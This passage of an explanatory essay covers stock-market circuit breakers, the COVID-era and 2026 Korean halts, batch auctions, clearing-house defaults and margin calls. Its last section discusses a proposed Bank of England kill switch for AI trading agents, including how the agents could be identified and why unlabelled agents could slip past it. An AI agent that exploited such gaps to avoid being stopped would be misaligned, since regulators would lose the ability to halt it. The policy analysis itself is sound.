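*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives a similar effect from a model in which optimists and pessimists trade one asset. The optimists borrow to buy more. If bad news arrived during a halt, they couldn't sell and might be unable to repay, so they sell shares to reduce their debts before the halt begins. The price then has to fall far enough for the pessimists to buy those shares. As the price nears the threshold, volatility rises, and the market becomes more likely to reach the threshold than it would be without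 the rule. The rule also narrows the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices, so a regulator who looked only at that gap would think the halt had calmed the market.

In the main version of the model, a halt lasts for the rest of the day, so it resembles the halt at China's 7% threshold more than a 15-minute pause. Investors in China also had other reasons to sell, because the currency was falling and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The CSI 300 rose about 2% on the first day without the rule but fell about 5% on the next, so removing the rule did not end the decline.

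### Whether buyers come back

Greenwald and Stein made the opposing case in 1991. In a very fast fall, someone who sends an order to buy can't tell what price they will pay, so many willing buyers stay away. A pause followed by an auction lets them see how much others want to sell, and at what price. Traders with margin calls also gain time to find cash elsewhere. The five-second pause in futures trading on 6 May 2010 fits this account, since buyers returned right afterwards.

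The American rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the COVID-19 pandemic. Each halt came at the 7% threshold, and three came within about five minutes of the opening.

South Korea had many more cases in 2026. Its exchange stops trading for 20 minutes when the main index, the KOSPI, has been down at least 8% for one minute, and then holds a ten-minute auction, according to UA.News' *Trading halted in South Korea after KOSPI fell more than 8%* (2026). During the halt, traders can cancel orders but not enter new ones. The exchange has further thresholds at 15% and 20%.

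A milder rule, called a sidecar, briefly restrains selling by programs when index futures drop more than 5%. On 26 June the sidecar took effect at about 11:12 a.m., but the whole market still halted 58 minutes later (The Korea Times, *KOSPI slides nearly 6% amid profit-taking in chips*, 2026). That was the second full halt in a week.

On 6 November, after the fall in American technology shares, the halt came at 9:03 a.m., two minutes after the KOSPI opened 2.2% down. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) counts it as the tenth of the year, while IBTimes Australia's *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker* notes that other outlets counted it as the eleventh. The index fell as much as 8.7% from the previous close before recovering part of the loss.

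| Date of halt | Threshold | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 9 March 2020 | 7% | 7.6% |
| United States, 12 March 2020 | 7% | 9.5% |
| United States, 16 March 2020 | 7% | 12.0% |
| United States, 18 March 2020 | 7% | 5.2% |
| South Korea, 26 June 2026 | 8% | 5.8% |
| South Korea, 15 October 2026 | 8% | 7.6% |
| South Korea, 6 November 2026 | 8% | 6.0% |

On four of these days the market closed above the level that triggered the halt, and on the other three it closed lower. The four higher closes don't show that the halts worked, because prices might have recovered without them.

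The effect of a halt is hard to measure because halts always follow extreme falls. Suppose price moves in successive 15-minute periods are pure chance, and an exchange halts trading after the worst 1% of them. The next move will be milder 99 times out of 100, even if the halt does nothing. Prices can also seem to be drawn towards the halt threshold, which is called the magnet effect, when they are not, because every day that reaches a 7% fall must first pass 6% and 6.5%.

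Researchers could compare days when the index fell 7%, enough to trigger a halt, with days when it fell only 6.9%, to help isolate the effect of the halt once it starts. This comparison wouldn't measure the rush to trade before a halt, because traders on both kinds of day knew that one was close. To measure that rush, researchers would need to observe the same market on the same day without the rule.

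In 2021 a working group set up by the American exchanges concluded that the March 2020 halts had calmed trading without doing harm, and recommended keeping the thresholds. It had only four halts to study, and the exchanges were judging their own rule. South Korea has had more halts, but all in one unusual market, where two chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, make up more than half of the index. By 23 November the KOSPI had fallen by half from its peak, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia surges 33% after reinstating Jensen Huang, reviving AI trade*. The 20-minute halts aren't designed to prevent a decline that lasts months.

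### When only part of a market stops

Halts can themselves cause problems when they stop some securities but leave related ones trading. On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, US share prices dropped sharply at the opening. SEC staff later counted 1,278 halts that day in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, most of them in the funds. The market-wide halt did not take effect because the S&P 500 fell only a little over 5% at its lowest.

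An exchange-traded fund owns a basket of shares, and its own shares trade on an exchange. Arbitrage normally keeps the fund's price close to the value of its basket. That morning many shares opened late or were paused, so arbitrage traders couldn't work out what a fund was worth or hedge a purchase of it, and many of these traders stopped trading. One large S&P 500 fund fell to about a quarter below its previous close, several times the fall in the index.

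Price bands then slowed the recovery. For example, a fund worth $100 might have fallen to $74, with a band that lets its price rise 10% before trading pauses. If each pause ends with the price at the top of the old band, the price rises to $81.40, then $89.54, then $98.49, so trading pauses three times before the fund can trade at $100. Exchanges later changed the reopening auction so that the permitted range widens when buyers and sellers can't agree on a price within it.

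The same separation can happen across borders. South Korea's exchange suspended shares and derivatives together on 6 November, which at least stopped trading on both sides of a hedge. But US-listed funds that own Korean shares can keep trading during a halt in Seoul, and UA.News warns that their prices may drift from the value of those shares.

A price limit on futures is gentler, since traders can keep trading at prices within the limit. On 23 November 2026, Nasdaq 100 futures rose 7% at about 9:20 a.m., after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. According to CoinGape's *Nasdaq Halts Futures Trading After 7% Surge, Stocks Surge at Market Open* (2026), they reached the maximum that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's rules allow outside normal share-trading hours. Both that article and IBTimes Australia's *Nasdaq Rockets 7% in Massive Tech Rebound as Nvidia Soars* describe a brief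 halt. The exchange may also have applied a separate rule. In 2020, BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. stock limit rules halted Nasdaq trading as futures soared* described that rule as stopping futures for two minutes after a 3.5% move within an hour.

The futures limit probably had little effect. Four minutes after the share market opened, the Nasdaq 100 was up more than 6%, close to where the futures had stopped. Nvidia's shares finished the day 31.5% higher, according to Associated Press figures in AM800 CKLW's *Tech stocks wane a day after a Huang rally*. The stock's price band did not prevent this because the day's first reference price is normally the opening price, regardless of any overnight move.

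### Trading in short auctions

Halts interrupt trading only in an emergency. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes a permanent change called frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then clear them all at one price.

For example, suppose that within one interval sellers offer 400 shares at $100 or more and another 300 at $102 or more. Buyers want 300 shares at up to $101 and another 100 at up to $100. At $100, buyers want 400 shares and sellers offer 400, so all 400 trade at that price, regardless of which order arrived first.

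Being slightly faster than other traders currently makes a great difference. When S&P 500 futures rise in Chicago, a fund that tracks the index is briefly underpriced in New York. The first program to arrive buys it from a market maker who hasn't yet updated the price. Budish and his co-authors found about 800 such opportunities a day, worth roughly $75 million a year in total. Their typical length shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed. Firms were spending large sums on speed to compete for the same profits.

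Batch auctions would remove most of the advantage of being slightly faster than other firms. If auctions take place every tenth of a second, a firm that is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than its rivals benefits only when news arrives in the last thousandth of the interval. The rest of the time, everyone's orders reach the same auction, so the firms have to compete on price.

There is good evidence that the race exists and costs investors money. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) examined nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange, including the failed orders that ordinary records leave out. Races occurred about once a minute in each large company's shares and made up about a fifth of trading. The researchers estimated that ending them would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%.

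There is much less evidence on cascades. Budish, Cramton and Shim suggest that batch auctions would make markets more stable because programs would have time to process information before acting, but they didn't test this in a crash. The steepest fall in futures on 6 May 2010 lasted about four and a half minutes, long enough for 2,700 auctions at one every tenth of a second. If the selling program had brought more contracts to each auction than buyers wanted, the price would have dropped from one auction to the next.

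Collecting orders for periodic auctions helps when buyers arrive slightly too late, but not when they have switched off their programs. Taiwan's stock exchange ran its ordinary trading as auctions every few seconds until 23 March 2020, and its main index still lost more than a fifth of its value in the weeks before that date. The fall followed news about the pandemic, so it doesn't show how auctions would cope with forced sales. Holding auctions several minutes apart would give buyers more time but delay every hedge.

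### Clearing houses

Whatever the speed of trading, someone must make sure that both sides of each contract pay. A clearing house does this by having a separate contract with each trader, in place of one between the two traders. If the losing trader defaults, the clearing house must still find the money to pay the winner.

A clearing house collects two kinds of margin from its members. Initial margin is a deposit against losses that might occur while the clearing house closes a defaulter's positions. Variation margin settles each day's actual gains and losses, so the loser pays and the clearing house passes the money to the winner. Members also contribute to a shared default fund.

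Suppose closing a defaulter's positions costs €200 million. The clearing house first uses the defaulter's margin, say €130 million, and then the defaulter's contribution to the default fund, say €10 million. It then uses some of its own capital, perhaps €10 million, which gives its owners a reason to set margins carefully. The remaining €50 million comes from the default fund contributions of members who did not default.

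Nasdaq Clearing, in Stockholm, reached that last layer in September 2018. Einar Aas, a Norwegian who traded for himself, had bet that the difference between Nordic and German electricity prices would narrow. On 10 September it widened by about 17 times its normal daily movement, and he couldn't meet the margin call. The clearing house sold his positions in an auction with only a few invited members. His margin and contribution fell €114 million short of the loss. Nasdaq's own capital covered €7 million of this, and the members' fund covered the other €107 million, about two thirds of what the fund held.

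The fund worked as intended, since no other member failed. But it passed one trader's loss to firms that had never dealt with him, and those firms had to refill the fund within days. They could afford to in a calm week, but if several had already been short of cash, the request for more money might have caused another default. An auction with few bidders can also increase the loss, because they can demand a large discount when the seller has to sell.

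### When margin calls drain the other traders

Margin protects the clearing house best if it rises when prices become more volatile, which is also when traders find cash hardest to raise. In a 2022 review, the Basel Committee and two other international groups of regulators measured the margin calls of March 2020. Daily variation margin calls by clearing houses reached $140 billion on 9 March, the day of the first American trading halt, and initial margin rose by about $300 billion over the month. Clearing houses pass variation margin on to the traders who gained, who may spend or keep it instead of lending it, but they hold on to initial margin, so traders can't use it.

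Even a well-hedged firm can run short of cash. Suppose a hydroelectric company will produce a million megawatt-hours next winter and uses futures to lock in a price of €100 for each. If the market price jumps to €300, it owes €200 million of variation margin now. It will get that money back only in winter, when it sells its electricity at the higher price. If the clearing house also raises initial margin from €10 to €40 per megawatt-hour, the company needs another €30 million. The company has lost nothing overall, but it has to find €230 million, perhaps by selling other assets into a falling market.

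Nordic power companies faced this problem in 2022, after Russia cut gas supplies to Europe. Fortum, a Finnish company, said in August that its collateral at Nasdaq's clearing house had risen by about €1 billion in a week, to €5 billion. In early September the Swedish and Finnish governments offered loans and guarantees worth tens of billions of euros to keep such firms from defaulting. The companies had enough electricity to sell, but their margin calls were due before they would be paid for the next winter's production.

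Clearing houses can soften this by collecting more margin in quiet times. One method allowed under European rules adds 25% to the calculated margin and lets the clearing house use up that buffer in a crisis. If the calculated margin is €10, traders deposit €12.50, and they owe nothing more if it then rises to €12.50. A rise to €40 would still require another €27.50. The method works for moderate swings, but every trader has to leave extra cash idle the rest of the time.

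### A switch for AI trading

The Bank of England is considering a switch that would go further than any of these rules by stopping a particular kind of trader. It is meant for a crash caused by faulty AI models. In *Agents of change*, the published text of her June speech, Breeden (2026) presented the switch as something for the Bank to explore in its simulations, alongside making markets more resilient and building public policy aims into agents' objectives. She did not specify a trigger, a signal or which markets it would cover.

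The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wrote in September that regulation was not the right place to start and that "credible points of intervention must come first", as quoted in The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. The switch is therefore closer to a research question than to a planned rule, and the Bank has not yet said publicly how it would solve the design problems below.

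Somebody would have to operate a kill switch. An exchange can act automatically within a fraction of a second, but it sees only its own market. A regulator can gather information from several markets but may need longer than the few minutes a flash crash lasts. Brokers could cut off their own customers. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, suggests that withdrawing agents' access to payment networks could work as a kill switch. It adds that enforcement wouldn't have to be perfect, because a few central networks handle so many transactions. Some financial firms already restrict outside programs' access to customers' accounts, according to Business Quarter. The company that supplies a model could also switch it off, but that would disable any research and risk monitoring that used the same model.

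The signal is harder to choose. Regulators can't tell from a fall in prices alone who caused it, and the funds that sold heavily in November 2026 followed fixed rules. A switch aimed at AI agents would need a way to identify their orders. Business Quarter reports that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. European rules already require trading firms to record which of their algorithms made an investment decision. But that record doesn't show whether the algorithm is a language model, and it can miss an agent that a customer runs at home and connects to an ordinary account. If only labelled agents had to stop, their owners would also have a reason not to label them.

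A signal that gives a false alarm on one trading day in 1,000 would wrongly stop all the market's AI agents about once every four years. If the Bank applied the signal separately to 500 companies' shares, it would wrongly stop agents from trading one company's shares about every second day. Traders who expected the switch to operate might also sell first, as they may before an ordinary halt.

A switch that covered only London would leave agents free to sell the same companies' shares, or futures on them, in Frankfurt or New York. Stopping arbitrage agents could keep a fall from spreading, but it could also leave sellers in one market with too few buyers, as Menkveld and Yueshen think happened in 2010. Stopping market-making agents would remove buyers too. Authorities in several countries would have to agree on a signal in advance, because there would be no time to negotiate during a crash.

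Stopping an agent can also leave its owner with an unhedged position. Suppose an agent holds £10 million of shares and has hedged them by selling £10 million of futures. It starts to close both positions, but the switch stops it after it has sold the shares and before it has bought back the futures. The owner no longer has the shares to offset a loss on the futures. If the market rises 5% while the agent is frozen, the owner loses £500,000, and the clearing house may demand the money that day.

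An exception for orders that reduce a frozen agent's risk would allow the sales that the switch is meant to stop, because an agent that simply owns shares reduces its risk by selling them. The order freeze that worked well in Wang and Saxena's simulated market avoided this difficulty because each agent held a single share and no hedge. A narrower exception could allow only orders that close the open half of a hedge, but the broker would need to know which positions belong together, including those held at other brokers. Firms could instead keep staff ready to take over the positions by hand, but they would have to understand trades they hadn't made, just when prices were moving fastest.
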